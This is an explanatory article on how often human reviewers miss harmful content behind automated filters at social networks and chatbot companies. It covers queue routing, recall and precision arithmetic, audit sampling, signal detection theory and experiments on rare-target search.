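# How reliable human reviewers are behind automated content filters

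## How content reaches a human reviewer

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks a service's rules or the law, and acting on it. Social networks moderate posts, pictures and videos, and chatbot companies moderate the conversations people have with their chatbots. Both handle far more material than people could review, so large services screen it with software first. This software, called a filter, is an automated classifier that scores each piece of content and then blocks it, passes it, or sends it to a human reviewer to decide when the filter can't.

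How often reviewers make mistakes depends a good deal on which items reach them and in what order, and on how much has already been decided by then.

### One item, from score to specialist

Suppose a man spends several evenings asking a chatbot where a former employer parks, when she leaves work, and how far the sound of a certain rifle carries. A filter scores the conversation. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), such scores often run from 0 to 1 and represent the classifier's confidence that an item belongs to a category such as hate speech or, in this case, planned violence.

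The company has to pick a threshold score above which something happens. With a high threshold, few items are flagged and most of them are harmful, but harmful items that the classifier was less sure about are missed. A lower threshold catches more of those, along with a lot of harmless talk. According to TSPA, the choice may depend on a limit on false alarms, the setting in which the filter runs, and the number of items reviewers can get through. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* recommends keeping incoming work in balance with the available staff, and points out that a team can change the amount of incoming work by moving the threshold. So whether anyone reads the conversation about the former employer may depend on how many reviewers the company has hired.

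A conversation is flagged once its score crosses the threshold, and what happens to it next is decided separately. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Items sent to people join a queue, which is rarely handled in order of arrival. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that routes each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, then ranks the items so that reviewers see possible terrorism, suicide risk and fast-spreading violations early. Software may also merge duplicate reports, group similar items and pick out keywords, according to TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems*. As a result, reviewers who open a flagged item often already know that software found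 something suspicious in it, and roughly what it was.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fairly full public description of the human stages of review at an AI company. The company's detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files). When one of these tools flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may conclude that the user broke the rules or might carry out an act of violence. The reviewer may instead dismiss the case, lower its priority or escalate it. Escalation means passing an item from the filter to a reviewer or, as here, from one reviewer to a more senior or specialised one.

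If the man asking about his former employer has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off his access at once, and may ban his other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it in depth and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases gets this far, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions. OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers of such conversations as a small team with the authority to ban accounts.

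The April account gives no numbers for any of these stages. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) has since reported the number of referrals, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many conversations they came from or give figures for earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027. The referral count can't show how reliable the reviewers are until a report like this gives the number of flagged items they read and dismissed, and how many of those dismissals were mistakes.

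### Blocking first or asking first

Human reviewers work behind automated filters in two different ways. In the first, the filter blocks content and a person may later release it. OpenAI does this with GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. Its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that the company may prevent a GPT's distribution when automated tools detect a problem, and the builder can then edit it or appeal. In the second, the filter only refers a post or account to a reviewer, and the post stays up or the account stays open until a person acts.

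A service can combine automated action with human review. In TSPA's illustration, the system automatically removes anything scoring above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person. At OpenAI, software may block a reply in the middle of a chat, but a human reviewer later assesses whether the user is dangerous.

Whether a filter blocks content or only routes it to a reviewer matters most when the reviewer is wrong or late. If the reviewer wrongly upholds a block on harmless content, the owner knows about it and can complain. But when the reviewer approves harmful content that the filter only routed, the person best placed to notice is usually the one who wrote it, who has good reason to keep quiet, so these mistakes tend to stay hidden until somebody gets hurt.

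Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently outperform existing ones in testing. People still make the complex and high-impact decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to the police. This presumably leaves reviewers with a harder mix of cases, so accuracy figures from before the change may overstate how accurate reviewers are after it.

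### Routes around the filter

If the filter doesn't flag an item, reviewers normally don't see it, however alarming it would look to a person. Unflagged items can still reach a reviewer in a few other ways.

The most familiar route is a user report. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside its automated detection, and Meta and other social networks have long relied on them. User reports work best where content has an audience. In a private chat with a chatbot, the user is the only human reader and is unlikely to report themselves. Someone else can report the chat only if the user shares it. TSPA observes a similar problem on social platforms, where reports can be much fewer and slower in secretive or insular communities.

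Content can also reach a reviewer through outside tips. OpenAI says it responds to external notices, which may point to material that no user has reported.

An investigation of one account or campaign can also turn up content that no filter had flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation, including a website of misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia.

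Unlike the other routes, random sampling doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. Staff draw items at random from everything on the service and review them carefully, mainly to estimate how much harmful content there is. TSPA calls this expensive because it takes up good reviewers' time and removes very little harmful content. The rarer the violation, the larger the sample has to be, and for something like a planned attack it would have to be enormous. In practice, a company can use sampling to estimate roughly how much spam its filter lets through, but it learns very little about the rarest and worst content.

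### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a service carries 1,000 messages, ten of which are threats. The filter flags 20 messages, and eight of those are threats.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of the items examined that are harmful | 10 of 1,000 messages, or 1% |
| Recall | The share of harmful items that the filter flags | 8 of 10 threats, or 80% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are harmful | 8 of 20 flagged messages, or 40% |
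| Miss | A harmful item that a filter or a reviewer judges harmless | Either of the 2 threats the filter passed |
| Miss rate | The share of harmful items examined that the filter or reviewer judges harmless | 2 of 10 threats, or 20% |
| False alarm | A harmless item that a filter or a reviewer judges harmful | Any of the 12 harmless messages the filter flagged |

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of the harmful items they see that they wrongly dismiss. Someone who dismisses two of the eight flagged threats has a miss rate of 25%, regardless of how many threats the filter missed. Prevalence is 1% on the service but 40% in the queue, because the reviewer sees only flagged items and the prevalence among those equals the filter's precision. This difference matters because people miss more of what they are looking for when it becomes rare, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect.

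A filter's precision can improve while its recall stays about the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released a filter for images of child sexual abuse. The company estimates that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Recall would stay about the same, and precision would nearly double because there would be about half as many flagged images for the same number of abusive ones. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the filter's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This figure measures precision, assuming the reviewers' verdicts are correct. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the filter detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall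 for that kind of image only.

Some published percentages are easily mistaken for recall. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads of the video within days, and TSPA repeats the company's figure that automated systems blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. That 80% is a share of the copies Facebook removed. It isn't recall, because the total excludes any copies that both software and people missed. Meta defines its *False Positive Volume* as the number of harmless items that enforcement systems or human reviewers wrongly remove, so the figure doesn't separate the reviewers' errors from the systems' errors.

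### Unseen, misjudged, or seen and left alone

Harmful content can get through a service that has both a filter and reviewers because of three different failures, each of which needs a different fix.

An item may never reach a human reviewer because the filter scored it too low or because the company was not looking for that kind of harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A flagged item can also go unseen if the queue is long enough. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

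In other cases a reviewer saw the item and wrongly judged it harmless. Most of the experiments on human detection measure this kind of error.

An organisation can also fail to act after a reviewer recognises the danger. OpenAI staff reviewed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge school attacker in June 2025, and some recommended telling the police, but leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

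Published figures often don't separate these categories. Meta says that one of its new AI systems stops 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details "that no existing review team had caught". It doesn't say whether reviewers looked at those attempts and let them through, which would reflect very badly on their judgement, or whether the attempts never entered a queue, in which case the figure doesn't measure their judgement. Meta also says that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes, again without saying whether reviewers had seen the content they missed.

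### Why airports and hospitals come into it

Few published studies directly measure how often content moderators miss harmful items, partly because doing so requires knowing which items were harmful. Companies do check internally, and TSPA describes quality processes in which colleagues, subject experts or dedicated quality reviewers re-examine past decisions and classify the errors, including false negatives (misses). These checks are useful, but if the second reviewer misreads a coded phrase the same way the first did, the miss is recorded as a correct decision.

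Airport security and medical screening provide stronger evidence because mistakes are easier to identify. A tester can insert the image of a known weapon into a screener's stream of X-rays, and a later diagnosis can reveal that a radiologist missed a tumour visible on an earlier scan. Researchers have studied both jobs for decades. Like much of moderation, both involve looking for something rare and serious in a long run of ordinary material.

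Content review differs from baggage screening, though, in that a screener looking for a knife can see the whole suitcase in one picture. Some moderation is like that. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a nude image, which a reviewer may be able to judge just by looking, and contrasts it with bullying, where the answer often depends on the relationship between the people involved. Conversations can also be hard to review because of their length. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse, and TSPA says reviewers need guidance on how much of a long item to examine and how far back to go in a user's history. A reviewer can therefore miss the harm because the relevant part was never on the screen. Even a reviewer who reads every word may have to decide whether the man asking about parking and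 rifles is writing a thriller.

Findings about rarity, fatigue and trust in machines seem likely to apply at least partly to moderators, since they concern how people make repeated decisions. Findings about where people look in a picture probably apply much less. It isn't obvious whether moderators should have a higher or lower miss rate than airport baggage screeners. Conversations are more ambiguous than suitcases, which should make misses more common, but a queue of flagged items can contain a far higher share of real harm than airport bags do, which should make misses less common.

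## What the arithmetic of a two-stage check implies

Suppose a service carries 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter flags 90% of the harmful items and 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers' queue then holds 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless items, 10,890 in all, so 8.3% of what reviewers see is harmful. Suppose also that the reviewers catch 70% of the harmful items they see.

| What happens to the 1,000 harmful items | Number |
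|---|---|
| The filter flags them and a reviewer catches them | 630 |
| The filter flags them and a reviewer passes them | 270 |
| The filter passes them and no reviewer sees them | 100 |

The service catches 63% of the harm, less than either stage would alone, because an item counts as caught only if both the filter and the reviewer identify it as harmful. A reviewer who only sees flagged items can't raise recall above the filter's 90%, but does improve precision by clearing most of the 9,990 harmless items.

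The reviewers miss more harmful items than the filter here, 270 against 100, but their misses are much easier to find. They dismissed at most 10,260 items, so at least one in 38 of them is harmful, and a second reader could learn a good deal by checking a few hundred. The filter's 100 misses are among 989,110 unflagged items, or about one in 9,900.

### Looking for the hundred

An auditor who reads 10,000 unflagged items at random, nearly as many as the whole queue, will find about one harmful item on average. About 36% of such samples contain none, which leads the auditor to estimate the filter's recall at 100%. Finding one harmful item gives an estimate of 90%, the correct figure, and finding two gives 82%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which deals with the same problem in searches of large document collections, describes a scenario where this kind of estimate is biased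 strongly upward.

A sample with no hits still puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful items. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance of drawing n items and finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n draws with no hits. This is known as the rule of three. Drug safety staff use it when a side effect never appears in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to. For 10,000 draws with no hits, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 297 harmful items among the 989,110. The auditor can therefore say only that the filter's recall is probably above 75%.

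Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, set the target of estimating the rate of missed violations, p, to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. This takes roughly 96/p labels when p is small. In the worked example, it takes about 485,000 labels after a correction for the finite number of items, which is half of everything the filter passed.

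That target is stricter than necessary for estimating recall. When a filter catches far more than it misses, even a rough count of the misses gives a fairly good estimate of recall. An auditor who knew the number of misses to within 50% could place recall between about 86% and 95%, though this would still take around 132,000 labels, twelve times the reviewers' whole queue.

When violations are common, a company can afford to label a random sample large enough to meet the 20% target. Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in the visible comments of six Reddit communities, where these made up between 1.5% and 7% of comments. A random sample would have needed about 1,400 to 7,600 labels per community to meet the target.

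### Letting the scores guide the sample

The filter has already scored every item it passed, and an item that fell just short of the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scored close to zero. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the unflagged items into bands (strata) by score, samples each band separately, and weights each result by the size of the band. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the general formula for the variance of such an estimate. For a rate of missed harm it becomes

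$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

where W_k is band k's share of all unflagged items, p_k is the rate of harm in it and n_k is the number of items the auditor reads from it. The auditor can shrink the total by reading more from the bands that contribute most to it.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed items are among the 20,000 unflagged items closest to the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered through the remaining 969,110. The auditor reads 2,000 items from the first band and 8,000 from the second. The auditor should find about eight harmful items in the first sample, each representing ten in that band, and will most likely find none in the second. The standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 56 missed items, compared with 99 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 31,000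 labels to match that standard error.

How much labelling the method saves depends on how well the scores sort the items. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a classifier that picks out paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with firms. Over 1,000 repetitions, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. This was a very favourable case, because most of the paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9 and hardly any scored below 0.6. Wei and colleagues sorted Reddit comments with a model trained on a different community, and the method saved 15% to 42% of the labels.

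The method stops helping when the filter gives harmful items very low scores. If all 100 missed items had scored near zero, the auditor would find none of them among the 2,000 items labeled near the threshold, and there would be a 44% chance of finding none among the other 8,000 either. People who deliberately evade a filter are trying to produce such items. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still label a random sample from every band. If the auditor skips the low bands to save money, the estimate is no longer protected from bias. In this example, an audit of only the 20,000 near-misses would report no missed harm.

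To decide how to divide the work, the auditor first labels a small pilot sample in each band. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, adding more bands didn't help when violations were rare, because each band's pilot sample was too small to show how much its items varied.

These calculations assume that the auditor labels every item correctly. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) warns that human error is inherent in many audit procedures, and when harm is rare, even a small error rate greatly distorts the estimate of recall. An auditor who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful will report ten false hits in a random sample of 10,000, along with the one real hit. Scaled up, those eleven hits imply 1,088 missed items and a recall of 45%, when the filter's true recall is 90%. A second person can recheck the eleven hits in an afternoon,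 but nobody is going to recheck the other 9,989 items for harm the auditor overlooked.

### What reports and published figures can add

User reports offer a way to check recall with less work. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that confirmed reports set an upper limit on recall. If a service correctly removed T items, and later removed another C after users reported them, its recall can't be higher than T/(T + C). If users report 40 of the example filter's 100 misses and reviewers confirm them, its recall is at most 900/940, or 95.7%.

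The ceiling holds no matter how few people report or who they are, because missing reports only make it looser. It requires that T include everything removed by any route, and that the reviewers applied the same rules to the same evidence as the filter. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for some confirmed reports not being genuine misses. In a private chat with a chatbot, where almost nobody reports anything, the ceiling will be close to 100% and of little use.

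Counts of removals and appeals don't show how many removals were mistaken. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in which Meta's removals for adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled. The cause might have been more nudity, better detection or more mistakes. Successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the additional removals were mistaken, but the share is unknown because many people never appeal.

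Davy also complains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires little from platforms beyond such counts, and that its required accuracy indicators have so far been close to meaningless. Those indicators do include recall, though. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the template for the reports, requires the largest platforms to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", starting with the second half of 2025. The wording is odd because recall also depends on the misses, which the software did not remove.

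Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first figures in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. X reported a recall of 0.99, Facebook 0.52, and YouTube 0.0015 for user content but 0.9996 for advertisements. Differences that large probably reflect different ways of calculating recall more than different filters. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 alongside its recall of 0.52, which is possible when harm is rare. In the worked example, the filter's accuracy is 99.0%, while a filter that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

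### Sensitivity and criterion

So far the reviewers' 70% has been a fixed number, but two reviewers who are equally good at telling threats from jokes can have very different miss rates, because one wants more evidence before calling something a threat. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from the amount of evidence they require. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied it to automated alarms backed up by people in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms.

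The theory needs two measurements. The hit rate H is the share of harmful items that the reviewer calls harmful, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that the reviewer calls harmful. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A criterion of 0 means the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive criterion means the reviewer leans towards "harmless".

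A reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful items in the queue and misjudges 7% of the harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of about 0.5. A colleague who catches only 42% of the harmful items but misjudges 1.4% of the harmless ones also has a d′ of 2, with a criterion of 1.2. The two are equally able to tell harmful items from harmless ones but make different trade-offs between misses and false alarms, so comparing miss rates alone would make the second reviewer look far worse.

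Which trade-off is best? Suppose the evidence in each item can be placed on a single scale, with harmless items spread in a bell curve around −d′/2 and harmful ones around +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a point x on this scale, the evidence is e^(d′x) times as likely to have come from a harmful item as from a harmless one. The reviewer should also take into account how common harm is in the queue (the prevalence, p) and how much each kind of mistake costs. Saying "harmful" is the better choice when

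$$p \times e^{d'x} \times \text{cost of a miss} \;>\; (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

and the best criterion is the value of x at which the two sides are equal:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

A reviewer who uses this criterion has a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c*), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When both mistakes are equally bad, c* is the criterion that produces the fewest errors.

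With d′ = 2, equal costs and a prevalence of 50%, the logarithm and c* are both 0, and the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%. At a prevalence of 1%, c* rises to 2.3 and the hit rate falls to Φ(−1.3), about 10%, even though the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. When 99 items in 100 are harmless, even fairly suspicious evidence usually comes from a harmless item, so a reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible will let the item through.

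The table gives the best possible reviewer's hit rate for a d′ of 2, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Prevalence in the queue | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% (16%) | 98% (56%) | 99.9% (90%) |
| 8.3% | 42% (1.4%) | 83% (15%) | 98% (54%) |
| 1% | 10% (0.05%) | 44% (1.6%) | 84% (16%) |

In the worked example's queue, the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes catches 377 of the 900 harmful items. The reviewer who catches 630 makes more mistakes overall, about 970 against 660, because the extra catches come with about 560 extra false alarms. Accepting those extra false alarms is the right choice only if a miss is at least a few times as bad as a false alarm. Setting the criterion to catch exactly 70% amounts to treating a miss as about 4.3 times as bad.

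Most people would put the ratio far higher for a planned shooting. But a company that scores its reviewers on the percentage of decisions they get right is weighting both mistakes equally, regardless of its written safety policies, and a reviewer who wants a good score will learn to pass doubtful items. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer who passed everything unread would be right 99% of the time.

The formula also shows how much a filter helps by concentrating harmful items. Reviewers who minimise errors would catch 42% of the harmful items in the filtered queue. With the same d′, they would catch less than 1% of those in the raw stream, where the prevalence is 0.1%.

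Lowering the filter's threshold can reduce the number of harmful items that reviewers catch. Suppose a lower threshold raises the filter's recall from 90% to 95% but doubles the number of harmless items it flags. The queue then holds 950 harmful items among 20,930, and prevalence falls to 4.5%. A reviewer who minimises errors and can't see the scores now catches 30% of the harmful items, or about 285, compared with 377 from the smaller queue. A company can avoid this by telling reviewers which items scored high, or that misses matter more than false alarms.

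Real reviewers don't calculate any of this, so the table is a benchmark and can't predict how many items a given team will miss. People do seem to adjust in the direction the theory suggests. *You shall not pass*, which tested people checking for fake IDs, found that the rarity of fakes changed the criterion but not d′. Experiments on rare targets have measured the resulting misses in much more detail. But people may adjust too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people shifted their criterion in the direction an automated aid suggested, but by less than they should have.

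Some of the theory's assumptions fit content review badly. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes the standard version, which uses two bell curves of equal width. Harmful conversations probably vary more than harmless ones, ranging from open threats to a few odd questions about parking. If the widths differ, the formulas above are only approximate, and they are least reliable at low prevalence, where the answer depends on the tails of the curves.

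Signal detection theory also puts every item into one of two categories. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) objected that real events often belong partly to both, and proposed a version with degrees of membership. A conversation that might be research for a thriller is probably one such case. If experienced reviewers would split evenly over it, marking either verdict as an error reflects the judgment of whoever set the correct answer more than the reviewer's accuracy.

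A low d′ also doesn't show why reviewers make mistakes. Training might help a reviewer who misread the conversation, but one who never saw the relevant part needs a better review screen.

### When both stages struggle with the same items

The filter in the example misses 10% of harmful items, and the reviewers miss 30% of those it flags. Because the reviewers never see what the filter passed, the losses add up to 37% (10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%), or 370 items. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a loss of only 3%, or 30 items. That would make sense if reviewers read everything and either stage could catch an item by itself.

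Even if reviewers did read all 1,000,000 items, 3% would be right only if the two stages' mistakes were unrelated. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{filter missed})$$

and the last term is the reviewers' miss rate on the 100 items that the filter got wrong, which may be nothing like their average. Suppose they would miss 300 of the 1,000 harmful items, including 80 of those 100. Their overall miss rate is still 30%, but 80 items now get past both stages instead of 30. With the same two averages, the number could be anything from 0 to 100.

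The software and the reviewer probably miss some of the same cases. A coded phrase that is new to the software may also be new to the reviewer, and a threat spread thinly over weeks of conversation is hard for either to spot. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who check a moderation system share its rulebook, training and tools, so a policy they all misread can both inflate the audit figures and reduce successful appeals.

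On other items the overlap may be small. A filter can miss an item because of a misspelling that any reader understands at once, and human review is most useful for items like this. An average miss rate doesn't show which kind of item a service has more of.

The same issue affects the items that do reach the queue. Suppose that 600 of the 900 flagged harmful items are blatant and 300 are borderline, and that reviewers miss 10% of the blatant items and 70% of the borderline ones. They then miss 60 plus 210 items, the same 270 as before. If the company lets software remove the blatant items automatically and sends people only the rest, the reviewers' miss rate rises from 30% to 70%. Yet they are no worse at judging either kind of item, and the service as a whole misses 310 harmful items instead of 370. If the company kept testing its reviewers with blatant examples, it would record a miss rate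 of 10%, which doesn't measure their performance on the borderline items they now review.

Lowering the filter's threshold has the same problem. If this sends 50 of the filter's 100 misses to reviewers, and reviewers miss 80% of items like these, they catch ten more harmful items but have to read about 10,000 more harmless ones.

Overlap also makes a well-known method for estimating what everyone missed unreliable. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. A service could try this with its filter and its user reports. Suppose the filter flags 900 of 1,000 harmful items and users report 200. If the reports were independent of the filter's flags, 180 of the 200 would already be flagged, and the method would correctly give 900 × 200/180 = 1,000. But users and filters both tend to catch blatant content. If 196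 of the reported items were already flagged, the estimate would be 918, and the service would believe its filter had missed 18 items when it had missed 100. Agarwal and colleagues reject using the method to count wrongful removals for the same reason, calling its estimates "unstable to the point of uselessness".

To measure the overlap directly, people must judge items the filter passed, without seeing the scores, and there must be a way to find out later which items were harmful. Mammography meets both conditions, because radiologists read scans that the software rated as clear and some of those patients are later diagnosed with cancer. A content service has to search for the harmful items among the 989,110 it did not flag.

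## Experiments on finding rare targets

The 70% catch rate for reviewers in the worked example was assumed for the sake of the arithmetic. Psychologists have been measuring how often people overlook rare things since the 1960s, and most of the current research builds on a two-page article in *Nature*, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). In the study, people looked for a target in crowded pictures, somewhat like the X-rays that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

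Wolfe and colleagues also ran a version in which half the pictures contained a target, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. People missed the rare kinds more often than the common ones, even though they were finding targets regularly. This suggests that boredom from finding nothing in picture after picture doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets.

A very similar experiment two years later, in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, also makes it unlikely that people miss rare targets because they have had too little practice at recognising them. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each display held between 3 and 18 objects, and people could look for as long as they liked before pressing a key for "present" or "absent". They searched 200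 displays with a tool in half of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 1,000 with a tool in 2%. Half the people took the blocks in that order and half in reverse. The order made no systematic difference, even though those who did the 2% block last had already practised on displays containing 120 tools.

Ten of the twenty could not change an answer once they had given it. The table shows their average results and the d′ and criterion calculated from those averages with the earlier formulas.

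| Displays with a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The participants' ability to tell tools from other objects didn't change. They became less willing to press "present", which reduced both their hits and their false alarms. Someone trying to make as few errors as possible would have raised their criterion by about 1.0 between the first row and the last, so the participants' rise of 0.8 wasn't an overreaction. But Fleck and Mitroff had told them that it was imperative not to miss a tool.

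### Two ways to miss something

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an object a target. The other is the time a person will spend searching before answering "absent". When targets become rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

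Eye-tracking experiments suggest that people miss rare targets for two reasons. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, people look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, so they sometimes never look at the target. Hout and colleagues (2015) found that people also fail to recognise rare targets they are looking straight at. Collins and Schmidt (2026) start from that finding in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, which studies how people remember what they are searching for.

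A content reviewer who demands too much evidence might assume that a question about how far a rifle shot carries is research for a thriller. A reviewer who gives up too soon might close the conversation before reaching that question.

### Did people see the tool and press the wrong key?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were hasty keypresses rather than failures to see the target. When the answer is "absent" 98 times in 100, people get into a rhythm and may press the usual key just before they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff gave the other ten people in their experiment a correction key that let them reverse their previous answer while the next display was showing.

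Before corrections, these ten people missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools in the three blocks, much like the people without the key. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses. People in the group without the key may also have recognized their mistakes late, because they were on average 161 milliseconds slower just after missing a rare tool than just before it, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but answered too fast, and that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

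The correction key clearly helped people catch many targets they had first missed, but the claim that it eliminated the effect of rarity is harder to accept. Ten people saw 20 rare tools each, so the final miss rate of 10% represents about 20 misses. In a group this small, a real rise from 4% to 10% could easily fail a test of statistical significance.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let people correct their answers, in searches of simulated baggage, but people still frequently missed some types of rare targets. This makes sense if the objects are hard to make out. People may notice a hammer on a white background just after answering, in time to correct themselves, but may never notice a knife under a hairdryer in an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff's explanation also fits poorly with the version of the 2005 experiment that mixed common and rare targets, because people can't easily get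 into a rhythm of answering "absent" when half the pictures contain a target.

Hasty key presses probably explain some of the misses in fast laboratory tasks, but fewer of those in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff made a similar point. Their volunteers made 1,400 decisions in about 80 minutes, spending less than three seconds on each, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 a day. A moderator who clears photographs every few seconds works at roughly the laboratory pace. A moderator who spends ten minutes on a long conversation is unlikely to dismiss it by pressing the wrong key, so a miss would probably have another cause.

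### Seventy-eight forbidden items

Targets that appear in fewer than about one in 100 pictures are hard to study in a laboratory. To show someone 20 targets at a prevalence of 0.1%, a researcher has to show them 20,000 pictures. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of hand luggage.

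The game had 78 forbidden items, from water bottles to dynamite, and 30 of them each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. These figures come from about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science.

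Mitroff and Biggs found that the detection rate followed the logarithm of an item's frequency very closely (adjusted R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This means the rate fell by about the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer, whether the item had been common or already rare.

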